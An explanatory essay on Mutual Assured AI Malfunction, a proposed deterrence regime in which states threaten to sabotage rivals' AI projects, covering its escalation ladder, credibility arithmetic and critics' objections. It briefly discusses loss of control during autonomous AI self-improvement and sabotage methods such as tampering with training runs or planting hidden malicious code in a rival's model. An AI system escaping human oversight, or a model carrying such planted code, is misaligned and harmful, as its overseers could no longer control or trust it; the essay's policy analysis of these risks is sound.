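# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: Objections About Credibility, Preemption and Drawing Allies into Conflict

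## What is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states competing in artificial intelligence (AI), in which a state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is complete. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in the March 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy", which defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The name alludes to Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. The paper also covers keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and national competitiveness in AI.

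### The argument

A government with sole access to AI scientists and engineers far better than human ones could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay that restates the proposal and answers its critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider that speed more important than any single weapon. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at Hendrycks's centre.) The worst outcome for a nuclear power would be losing its deterrent, which works only if enough of its arsenal would survive a first strike. In an interview published as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave examples of how AI could undermine that deterrent: by helping to locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by devising a good missile defence.

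A lead of a few months would not ordinarily produce so large a gap. The paper attributes it to an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. Hendrycks gives the hypothetical example of a company with about 200 researchers that comes to run 100,000 AI copies of a world-class researcher, each at 100 times human speed. A small head start could then become a very large lead in capability. For that reason, the recursion is the paper's main example of a red line, an act that a deterring state says will trigger its response. Some critics doubt the premise. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, point out that capabilities rose at a digestible pace from 2022 to 2025, with China about six months behind the United States.

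If the rival builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, every other state depends on the rival's goodwill. Assurances of peaceful use would not count for much, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would take comfort in an American assurance. If the rival loses control, the system threatens every state, including the builder and its allies. That danger is greatest during a recursion, when AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. Other governments therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, as long as they believe the finished system would be powerful enough to matter. They do not have to predict whether its builders could control it, which is one of the hardest things to predict.

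The authors think states have the means as well as the motive to sabotage a rival's AI project. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in datacenters so large and hot that builders cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and a developer that tried to fix all this quickly would fall behind its competitors. In their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they argue that if Beijing were the first to reach the cusp of a recursively improving superintelligence, Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese AI datacenters, whether or not Beijing could control the result. They expect Beijing and Moscow to do the same if Washington got there first.

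Sabotage is supposed to deter the leading state because its leaders can foresee all this. If they expect rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, racing means they would spend heavily and risk war with little chance of success. Hendrycks expects states to compete in other fields instead, such as robotics, AI chips and drones, and to delay superintelligence until there are terms that more of them could accept, with shared benefits or a multilateral project. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the argument as a chain of three claims, taking the United States as the leader: China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States builds superintelligence alone; China therefore attacks the project; the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The last claim is easy to overlook, but deterrence would fail if the leader absorbed the sabotage,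 hit back and went on racing.

### The escalation ladder

The authors use the term maiming attack for any attack on a rival's AI project, from covert tampering to missile strikes. They arrange the options on an escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile steps from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Espionage. Governments spy on rival projects to learn what they are building and how far they have come. Intelligence agencies need little encouragement to do this.
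2. Covert sabotage. A state secretly degrades a project, for instance by interfering with the training of a model.
3. Overt cyberattack. A state disables AI datacenters or the infrastructure that supports them, and does so openly.
4. Kinetic strikes. A state uses physical force against AI facilities.
5. Broader hostilities. The threats, and eventually the attacks, reach assets that have nothing to do with AI.

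Hendrycks told Frazier that he thinks kinetic strikes "would be pretty needless" as long as states prepare less violent means. Delaney's list of what a desperate government might do extends to using nuclear weapons.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons for escalating in steps. Each step gives the target a chance to back down, and the deterring state can learn how well a mild measure works before trying a harsher one. Escalating in steps may also strengthen credibility, the degree to which the target believes that the deterrer can and will carry out its threat. Abecassis divides credibility into capability and will, either of which can be missing. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might doubt China's will, whatever its capability, and mistake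 a real warning for a bluff.

The ladder also contains two kinds of threat. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Abecassis's example is arming an ally so that it can resist an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the act's failure, as when governments threaten an aggressor with economic sanctions. Sabotaging the AI project itself is denial, while attacking unrelated assets is punishment. Drawing on the deterrence literature, Abecassis argues that credible denial tends to be more stable than punishment and less likely to cause escalation. A version of MAIM that could work only by threatening broader hostilities would therefore be much more dangerous than MAIM as proposed.

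### Keeping AI projects vulnerable

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that this kind of deterrence will emerge from the AI race on its own but will need to be maintained, and most of the paper's practical advice is about maintaining it.

One measure is for governments to agree on an escalation ladder by discussing, through official and unofficial channels, which AI projects they would treat as a threat and how they would respond. Without some shared understanding, the target of a limited cyberattack might mistake it for the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja want these talks to be ongoing so that red lines can change with the technology.

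The advice to build datacenters in remote places comes from nuclear strategy. The superpowers first aimed at each other's cities, but planners later turned towards military targets, an idea called city avoidance. Hendrycks wants a similar separation between AI targets and civilians. If the power plant that feeds a datacenter also feeds a city, an attack on the plant hurts civilians and invites a much angrier response.

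The advice against hardening is more surprising, since a government that thought its AI programme vital would usually want to bury its datacenters and lock down its laboratories. Under MAIM, doing so would take away a rival's means of stopping the project later, and so give the rival a reason to act sooner. Khoja says a state could threaten to maim a project merely because it was building a large underground datacenter. Hendrycks also argues against secrecy. He thinks security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, damage American competitiveness and make the situation less stable, and he cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which states accepted mutual inspection. Leaving a project open to observation also leaves it open to theft. Khoja accepts this, and says that stealing model weights, the files that make up a trained AI system, is arguably a type of maiming attack because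 it narrows the gap between the two states.

Inspections are meant to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary business, so that nobody attacks a datacenter that merely serves consumers. The proposals include verifying the location of AI chips and using AI to assist inspectors. The authors think the threat of a maiming attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections. They also envisage joint off-switches, which would let more than one state halt a project. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. In the meantime, Hendrycks wants the United States to improve its espionage and cyberattack capabilities, so the programme combines arms control with preparation for sabotage.

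### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and mutual assured destruction (MAD) both depend on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. They differ in the purpose and timing of the response.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance, such as an intelligence recursion |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the AI project is complete |
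| First aim of the response | Devastation of the attacker | Failure of the project |
| What must stay vulnerable | Each side's country | Each side's AI projects |
| Measure of success | No nuclear war | Some years without a destabilising superintelligence, until states reach a more verifiable arrangement |

Despite their similar names, MAIM and MAD differ in who acts first. A state that retaliates under MAD has already suffered the attack it feared, but under MAIM the deterring state has to make the first openly hostile move, against a rival that has not attacked it and can still hit back.

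Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made nuclear deterrence work. The red line is clear, the incoming attack is visible, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's forces survive, and their counterstrike very probably succeeds. The weapons do not escape their owner's control, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has none of these to the same degree. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison judges MAIM as a form of retaliation, which it is not. A state using MAIM does not need to survive a first strike, since it acts before there is one. Nobody needs to establish who carried out the sabotage either, since the risk of losing the project can deter anyway. They add that MAD has held up although several of its own assumptions came under strain.

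The reply succeeds on those two points but leaves others unanswered. A state that plans to act early still has to see what its rival is doing, decide that it is time to attack, and expect the attack to work. Khoja had conceded much of this in a comment under the essay by Wildeford and Delaney, agreeing that limited visibility and doubts about whether a maiming attack would succeed make MAIM less stable than MAD. He thought neither was a problem as long as security was poor and there were few frontier datacenters, but he expected that states would eventually have to deal with both.

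"Superintelligence Strategy" uses the term "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja write of "preemption" and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A preemptive attack aims to land before a rival's attack that the attacker thinks is imminent; the usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in 1967. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from growing stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. On the usual definitions, sabotage of an unfinished AI project is preventive, because the rival is building something and is not about to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that states will see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. The target would dispute this, and governments have generally found preemption much easier to justify than prevention.

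### A forecast or a recommendation?

Readers of the paper disagreed about whether MAIM is a description of how states will behave once they take superintelligence seriously or a policy they ought to adopt. Wildeford and Delaney found the paper unclear on this and tested MAIM only as a description.

Khoja answers them directly in his comment. He grants that the paper could have been clearer, then separates the two claims. The descriptive claim is that deterrence is attractive because AI projects that need vast concentrations of computing power are easy to watch and cripple, and states have an incentive to cripple them when a rival threatens to pull far ahead or lose control. MAIM also recommends that states preserve this mutual vulnerability as the facts change, for example if training comes to need less concentrated hardware or governments begin to harden their sites. States that liked the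 stability could then agree to keep their computing power centralised anyway, and to be open about where it is and what it is doing.

Even the descriptive half is a forecast of what governments will do once they believe that an intelligence explosion is possible. In the month the paper appeared, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and did not claim that China was already thinking in these terms. The absence of threats against datacenters in early 2025 is therefore weak evidence about whether he is right. The forecast could be wrong if governments never believe that an intelligence explosion is possible, or believe it too late.

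In his later review, Delaney reads the paper as defending both claims and estimates the probability that the description is correct. He puts the chance that China expects disempowerment at about 70%, the chance that it then attacks at about 60%, and the chance that the United States then acquiesces at about 60%. Each figure after the first assumes that the earlier claims hold, so multiplying them gives an overall probability of roughly 25%. These are one analyst's judgements, and the threshold is modest, since he counts the dynamic as having occurred if it slows AI development by at least six months. He treats it as a further question whether such a regime would last for the years or decades that slow, safe development might take.

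The recommendation does not depend on that estimate. A government that thinks the forecast unlikely could still want to make it come true if it judged an uncontrolled race to be worse, and one that finds it plausible could resist it. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could resist, by hardening its datacenters, hiding the state of its work and promising massive retaliation for any attack. Khoja calls the threat of all-out retaliation plausible though destabilising. By September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja had shifted the emphasis towards policy. They argue that the race will produce disorderly preemption by default, whether or not anyone has heard of MAIM, and they present their proposals as a way to make it less volatile. This position is more defensible, and it makes the case for MAIM depend on whether the proposed measures actually reduce that volatility.

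### The questions that critics have raised

The first of the main critiques came from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, on 13 March 2025. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) asked whether even a believable threat would stop a determined state, since the state could lose its AI programme whether it obeyed the threat or defied it. They also asked what would happen if a government attacked too early on poor intelligence, and how far the fighting might then spread.

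In April Abecassis asked whether sabotage can do more than delay a project, and whether a foreign government can tell when a red line has been crossed if AI research speeds up gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, who credit the RAND commentary for some of their points, asked whether China would dare to attack American datacenters if it might face a nuclear response. In August Jason Ross Arnold centred his critique on observation in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. He asked whether either side could follow the other's progress well enough to avoid both false alarms and fatal misses, and whether the fear of missing something would tempt each to strike first.

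Nearly all of this discussion concerns two countries. Wildeford and Delaney assume an American leader and a Chinese challenger, and Abecassis's essay leaves out cases in which a third party does the deterring. Yet the United States has allies, and in alliance theory, allies fear both entrapment and abandonment. Entrapment means being pulled by an ally into a conflict over interests one does not share, or shares only in part. In the 1950s, American officials worried that Chiang Kai-shek, in Taiwan, might drag the United States into a war with mainland China. Abandonment is an ally's failure to give support when it is needed, as when France failed to support Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that a recursion would gravely concern even the allies of the state that undertook it, because a loss of control would threaten them too. This raises the questions of whether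 those allies would help to stop it and who would support them if the target retaliated.

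## Would a threat to disable a rival's AI project be believed?

A government that hears a threat to disable its AI project may think that the other state cannot do it, or that the other state would not dare. These doubts, about capability and about will, correspond to two of the seven conditions that David Abecassis, in his MIRI essay, thinks a deterrent threat has to meet. He draws the list partly from *Understanding Deterrence* by Michael Mazarr, who is also one of the RAND critics of MAIM:

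1. The target cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to carry out the threat is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target stands to gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis illustrates the framework with American policy on Taiwan. The US government does not say exactly what it would do, but the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale Chinese attack, and the threat is possible military intervention together with severe economic harm. An invasion fleet is easy to detect, but an AI project has no equally clear sign, and the first three conditions raise a large problem. Even if the red line were perfectly visible, the other four conditions would still have to be met,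 and critics have doubts about each.

### Could sabotage stop a project, or only delay it?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a strong claim when they write that states seeking an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". Because this is a claim about denial, it depends on how well sabotage works. Their evidence is the fragility of large datacenters, lax security at the laboratories and the narrow supply chain for chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block that supply chain for months or years.

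Abecassis reviews the methods of attack and finds that most would only delay a project. For example, if an attacker tampered with a training run, the developers would probably notice before the run ended, because they track a model's performance closely during training. They could then restart from a copy saved before the damage and lose only the work done since that copy.

Attacks on the hardware would do more lasting damage. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010. According to Abecassis, it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware may be a harder target, because different organisations run it in different places and the machines are not all alike. Once operators saw chips failing, they could turn off the power before the attack spread. Abecassis expects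 conventional weapons to have the same difficulty hitting enough of the target.

The Stuxnet figure should be applied to AI with some caution, because the attackers wanted the worm to stay hidden, which limits how much a weapon can break at once. A government that attacked openly would not face that limit, but it would lose deniability, and the target would know whom to punish. The precedent is therefore most useful for judging covert sabotage, which a cautious government would try first.

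Abecassis also reports on tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and AI companies. In the two he names, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both projects. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample. The results also partly reflect what the people running the games already believe about sabotage, because someone has to decide how much damage each attack does. The games are therefore better evidence of what players are willing to try than of what sabotage can achieve.

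In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the basic threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The essay repeats an objection from an earlier RAND commentary that he wrote with Rehman and Mueller.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker has to hit. Destroying a country's AI industry may mean hitting hundreds of targets. To stop one intelligence recursion, the attacker needs to disable only the sites that can run it, and perhaps only some of them. Khoja thought in 2025 that there were still few frontier datacenters. But a government in a hurry could move the work to other sites, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers can rebuild destroyed datacenters and that methods of spreading training over many locations are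 improving. An attacker's list of targets might start short but grow with every strike. The chip supply chain is a tighter bottleneck, but blocking it mainly limits how fast a project can grow and doesn't affect the chips already installed.

Delaney adds two methods that do not require hitting everything. China might plant hidden malicious code in an American training run, or claim to have done so. American officials might then hesitate to trust their own models with weapons or military planning, which is where a decisive advantage would have to come from. This method takes few resources, and a bluff could work nearly as well as real sabotage, at least until the developers had checked. The other method is a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics over a wide area. Delaney thinks that a small number of detonations could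 set AI development back by years, and that the United States probably could not intercept them all. His view is therefore closer to Mazarr's than it looks. A state with nuclear weapons can stop a rival's AI programme if it is willing to use them, and the doubt about capability concerns actions short of nuclear use.

Sabotage that only delays a rival's AI project can be very valuable to the attacker but may still not deter the rival. A state that is six months behind can restore parity with an attack that delays the leader by six months, and it can repeat the attack or use the time to negotiate. But a government that expects to win the race in three years instead of two and a half has little reason to give up. Abecassis makes this point when he doubts that mere delay could deter a highly motivated state.

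The answer may also change with time. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict and avoid disrupting American technological progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match human abilities generally.) Mazarr likewise recommends that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure. If governments follow that advice, the threat to disable their projects will become less credible. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that such work is slow and expensive, which would keep the threat credible for some years. Whether it stays credible after that is uncertain, unless states agree to stay vulnerable.

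### Would a government dare to carry out the threat?

Even if China could cripple an American AI project, it would have to consider how the United States would respond. Wildeford and Delaney say the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility is that other threats can deter the sabotage itself. If China expects a cyberattack on a datacenter to bring a devastating response, it may decide to tolerate the American project. The United States, expecting this, can ignore China's warning and continue the project.

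They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, which they read as declaring that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a datacenter would presumably carry a greater risk of nuclear retaliation. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

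A policy document from 2018 is weak evidence of what a president would do in a crisis years later. The Biden administration issued its own review in 2022 and also declined to promise that the United States would use nuclear weapons only against nuclear attack. More importantly, the American threat also has a credibility problem. A nuclear response to a cyberattack that ruined a training run but killed nobody would be far out of proportion and would invite a nuclear reply, so Chinese planners might well not believe the threat. They would have more reason to fear a non-nuclear response, such as cyberattacks on China's own datacenters and power supply, which Washington could order with much less hesitation.

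Hendrycks and Khoja use similar evidence to make a different point, that deterrence can work without a precise red line. They write that American generals have indicated they would respond with nuclear force to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But if the example shows that vague threats deter cyberattacks, it also supports Wildeford and Delaney, because maiming attacks are cyberattacks of much the same kind. The United States might come to treat its largest datacenters as critical infrastructure, and a rival that has spared the grid for fear of the response would have the same reason to spare the datacenters. However, the rival might have spared the grid for other reasons. It had little to gain from a blackout in peacetime, whereas under MAIM it would believe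 that its survival was at stake.

China also faces a technical obstacle near the top of the escalation ladder. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, do not seem to let it strike the United States in a way that Washington would recognize as non-nuclear. American commanders would have to guess what an approaching missile was carrying, so a conventional strike on a datacenter could look like the start of a nuclear war. Beijing has an obvious reason to avoid giving that impression.

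Critics and defenders agree that attacks of this sort are far outside what governments now regard as normal. A missile strike on a data center would be a response to training an AI model, which is ordinary business. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that the logic of MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Delaney mentions the same precedent, and thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Both points are plausible, but the nuclear norms came after the world had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. States might have to change their ideas about AI before any comparable demonstration, because by then it could be too late to sabotage the project.

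Mazarr finds little sign of such a change so far. He writes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Leaders who see the race this way would have no reason to risk war over it. He allows that a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change their minds.

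No government has had to decide whether to disable a rival's AI project, so games are one of the few ways to study that decision. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game that a RAND team built to explore when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival. The team also wants to learn how players' beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks they accept. Those beliefs seem like the right thing to study, because an attack that would be reckless for a government expecting slow progress is arguably prudent for one that expects to be helpless within a year.

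"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends strengthening American cyberattack capabilities, a recommendation repeated in TIME. Stronger capabilities would help with the fourth condition on Abecassis's list. They would help with the fifth only indirectly, by giving leaders an option mild enough that they might use it.

### How likely is the whole sequence?

Delaney reaches his overall estimate of roughly 25% by multiplying the probabilities that China expects disempowerment (70%), that it then attacks (60%) and that the United States backs down (60%). His reasons for each probability are more informative than the overall estimate.

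For the first step, he expects China to follow American progress closely, since its intelligence services are good and American laboratories are leaky. He thinks a takeoff lasting months or years would give China time to notice. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Predicting what a new technology will do is also much harder than stealing its plans. And even a superintelligence may find it difficult to neutralise nuclear weapons, particularly where their control systems are not connected to outside networks. China might therefore think it could survive an American lead.

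Strategic logic favours the second step, because few governments would trust a promise of good behaviour from a state that nobody could punish for breaking it. Fear of escalation and the psychological and institutional difficulty of starting keep the figure down. China may also never fall far enough behind to need an attack if it can keep stealing American models or copying them soon after release, although its shortage of computing power could prevent it from making full use of what it steals.

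On the third step, Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. China might also offer to restrain its own programme in return, which would make it easier for Washington to accept a slowdown. But American politicians could regard backing down as weakness, or conclude from China's many past warnings that this one was empty too.

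Delaney calls the three steps largely independent, but he also says that China may be less likely to attack if it expects strong American escalation, which ties the second step to the third. If Beijing attacks only when it expects Washington to yield, attacks will tend to occur when yielding is likely, and 60% for the last step may be too low. The same connection could lower the estimate for the second step. Such changes would shift the total substantially. It would be about 45% with 80% for each of the last two steps, and about 11% with 40% for each. Delaney's 25% is probably best read as saying that the sequence is a serious possibility but not the default.

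### A worked example

A simple inequality shows how capability and will depend on each other. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project will bring it dominance if nobody interferes, *s* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *L* the loss that the deterring state would suffer from the rival's dominance. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage leads to a major war, and *W* the cost of that war. A state that weighs only these things carries out its threat if

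*p* × *s* × *L* > *q* × *W*.

The left side is the loss that sabotage is expected to avert, and the right side is the expected loss from the war it might cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 0.5, that dominance by the rival would mean a loss of 100 units, and that a major war would mean a loss of 300. If sabotage has a 60% chance of working, the left side is 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30, so the state should act if the chance of war is below 30 ÷ 300, or 10%. If sabotage has only a 20% chance of working, the left side falls to 10 and the highest tolerable chance of war is about 3%.

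Doubts about whether an attack would work become doubts about whether a government would launch it. A government that does not expect its attack to succeed has less reason to run the risks, and the target can work this out. The target can also shift the inequality in its favor by hardening its datacenters, which lowers *s*, and by promising fierce retaliation, which raises *q*.

The rungs of the escalation ladder differ in both respects, since the harsher measures are more likely to work and more likely to start a war. With *p*, *L* and *W* as before, three options might look like this:

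| Option | Chance of stopping the project (*s*) | Chance of major war (*q*) | Expected loss averted | Expected cost of war | Carry out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 20% | 1% | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| Overt cyberattack | 40% | 5% | 20 | 15 | Yes, narrowly |
| Missile strikes | 60% | 20% | 30 | 60 | No |

On these figures, the target should believe a threat of covert sabotage, which would probably fail, but not a threat of missile strikes, which would probably succeed. This is a problem for MAIM whatever the exact numbers, as long as escalation raises the risk of war faster than the chance of success. A method that was likely to work and unlikely to start a war would solve it, which is presumably why Hendrycks wants governments to invest in cyberattack capabilities before they need them.

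Beliefs about superintelligence matter at least as much as the choice of weapon. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power. A government that agreed with him might set *p* at 0.1. All three options would then fail the test, even covert sabotage, which would avert an expected loss of 2 but cause an expected loss of 3. A government that thought foreign domination as bad as a major war would set *L* at 300, and with *p* back at 0.5 it would be willing to use all three. So the two sides could agree about datacenters, missiles and the risk of war but disagree about whether the threat is credible.

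The inequality treats sabotage as a single attempt that either stops the project or fails, but delay is more likely, and a state could try again. It also assumes that doing nothing carries no risk of war, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect a race to superintelligence to produce conflict anyway. If they are right, *q* should count only the war risk that sabotage adds, which makes the threat easier to believe. The target also doesn't have to be certain of an attack to be deterred, since a leader who puts the chance at one in three may hesitate to spend tens of billions of dollars on the project.

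### Would the target give in if it believed the threat?

Even a threat that is believed can fail Abecassis's sixth condition, which compares the threatened loss with the gains. Rehman and colleagues doubted that a believable threat would meet it, because stopping an AI programme would involve "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". On this view, a state may as well race, because it loses its programme only if the attack comes and works.

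The argument is sound if the programme is all that the target can lose. How much more the attacker would have to threaten depends on *s*, again the chance that sabotage stops the project. Say the finished project is worth 100 units to its builder, and *C* is the extra harm the builder suffers if the sabotage succeeds. If we assume for now that obeying is worth nothing, racing stops being attractive when *s* × *C* is greater than (1 − *s*) × 100. If sabotage is 90% likely to succeed, an extra harm of about 11 units is enough. At 60% the attacker needs to threaten about 67 units, and at 20% it needs 400, or four times the value of the finished project.

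Abecassis worries that weak denial pushes a state towards punishment, and this arithmetic shows why. A state that cannot make the AI project's failure nearly certain has to threaten harm well beyond the project, which the ladder reaches only at its last rung. The necessary harm rises further if the target doubts that the state will attack. If the target puts the chance of an attack at 60%, and the chance that an attack would succeed at 60%, the overall chance of being stopped is 36% and the necessary harm is about 178 units.

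But Rehman and colleagues overstate what a state would lose by complying. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie MAIM's threats to especially risky methods, above all the intelligence recursion, rather than to all AI research. A state that gave up the recursion would keep its datacenters, its commercial AI industry and research directed by people. If what it kept were worth 30 units, a 60% chance of successful sabotage would need only about 17 units of extra harm to make racing unattractive, instead of 67. An overt attack that destroyed billions of dollars' worth of hardware might do that much harm by itself, but a spoiled training run would not, so RAND's argument is much stronger against covert sabotage than against harsher attacks.

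Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to deter a state determined to race whatever the consequences. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project whether or not an attack came, which would leave less for research. Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods would encourage it to choose safer ones. And if it continued despite warnings, demands for inspection and mild attacks, other governments would learn how hostile its intentions were and could justify stronger measures.

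The second of these benefits seems the most valuable, though it depends on outsiders being able to tell a recursion from ordinary research. The first has a drawback that Hendrycks and Khoja don't address. Money spent on hardening slows the project now but makes later sabotage less likely to succeed, so a threat that fails to stop the target may weaken later threats. The third describes how the deterring state would decide to escalate after deterrence had failed. All three would give MAIM some value in slowing or redirecting a race, but they fall short of the original promise that no state would dare to make the attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja rest that promise on their expectation that no state would in practice race regardless of the consequences when faced with such a response.

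Whether they are right depends partly on the seventh condition, how leaders respond to costs and risks. Abecassis thinks this could help MAIM, because governments are often risk-averse and a high probability of losing an enormous investment might deter them even when the average payoff favoured racing. But he says that fear of what a rival will do, pressure at home, or a sense of impending crisis might lead them to gamble. Private firms also do much of the work, so a government that fears losing the race may let them press ahead without ever deciding to defy the threat, because stepping in could spoil its chance of winning.

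The target must also believe that obedience will spare it. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) first models the race between the United States and China as a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation brings the most economic growth in his model, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Threats of sabotage would be believable there but would not deter the target, because the sabotage comes whether or not it holds back. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Root finds conditions for cooperation only when he includes cumulative dangers such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology.

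Root's result depends on the payoffs he assigns, so it doesn't establish which game governments are actually playing. But it does show that, to deter a recursion, a state must convince its rival both that it will attack if the recursion begins and that it won't otherwise. The argument about credibility tends to leave out the second assurance, which may be harder to give because the covert methods that are easiest to believe in are also ones a state could use at any time without admitting it.

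## Can anyone tell when the threat should be carried out?

A state that intends to attack only if a recursion begins must be able to tell a recursion from the ordinary work of an AI company. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish the fully autonomous research of a recursion from "current AI-assisted AI R&D". Anyone who could see thousands of AI researchers working without people could tell them from a company using coding assistants. The difference is harder to identify earlier, while people are still involved but do less and less of the work.

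### Why the line is hard to draw

In his MIRI essay, Abecassis's main objection to MAIM is that it lacks a clear red line that rivals can monitor. He worries about "salami slicing", a tactic familiar from Ukraine and Taiwan, in which an aggressor advances in steps so small that no single one seems to justify a response. AI companies might do this without intending to. He expects the speedup developers get from their models to grow smoothly, so a rival waiting for a sudden change may never see one.

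A government could set the line earlier, at the abilities that would make a recursion possible. But training a model to be the best in the world at programming will probably also make it better at AI research, even if no one intends that. A line drawn at research ability would therefore cover a great deal of commercial AI, although the MAIM paper seems to promise that states can benefit from safe progress without provoking each other. Abecassis would rather move the line back to chips and concentrations of computing power.

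Even the developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also improve after its main training run, when developers train it further on particular skills (post-training) or add software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks (scaffolding). An inspector who tested a model in March could find that by September the company was running a much more capable system built on the same model.

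Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe the problem in terms of breakout time, the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Rivals have to detect the advance and respond within that time. They have a good chance of disrupting it if dangerous abilities require a very large training run, but may get almost no warning if a little post-training on an existing model is enough. Barnett and Scher add that once a state has AI that can automate AI research, its breakout time may be very short even with limited computing power. States might then have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones, and the deletion would be hard to verify because software is easy to copy.

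### Arnold's observability problem

Writing in AI Frontiers, Arnold expects two kinds of error under MAIM and thinks either could threaten a state's survival. The first is a false positive. For example, American intelligence might see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. The United States would then sabotage a harmless project, and China would retaliate. The second is a false negative. American intelligence might miss a powerful new model architecture, and China would reach superintelligence unopposed.

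He expects such errors partly because governments would be watching the wrong things. The MAIM paper stresses computing power, chips and datacenters, which are large and easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less and needed much less infrastructure than the leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. R1 is decent evidence that a government can count a rival's chips and still misjudge what the rival can do with them, although the model was not close to superintelligence.

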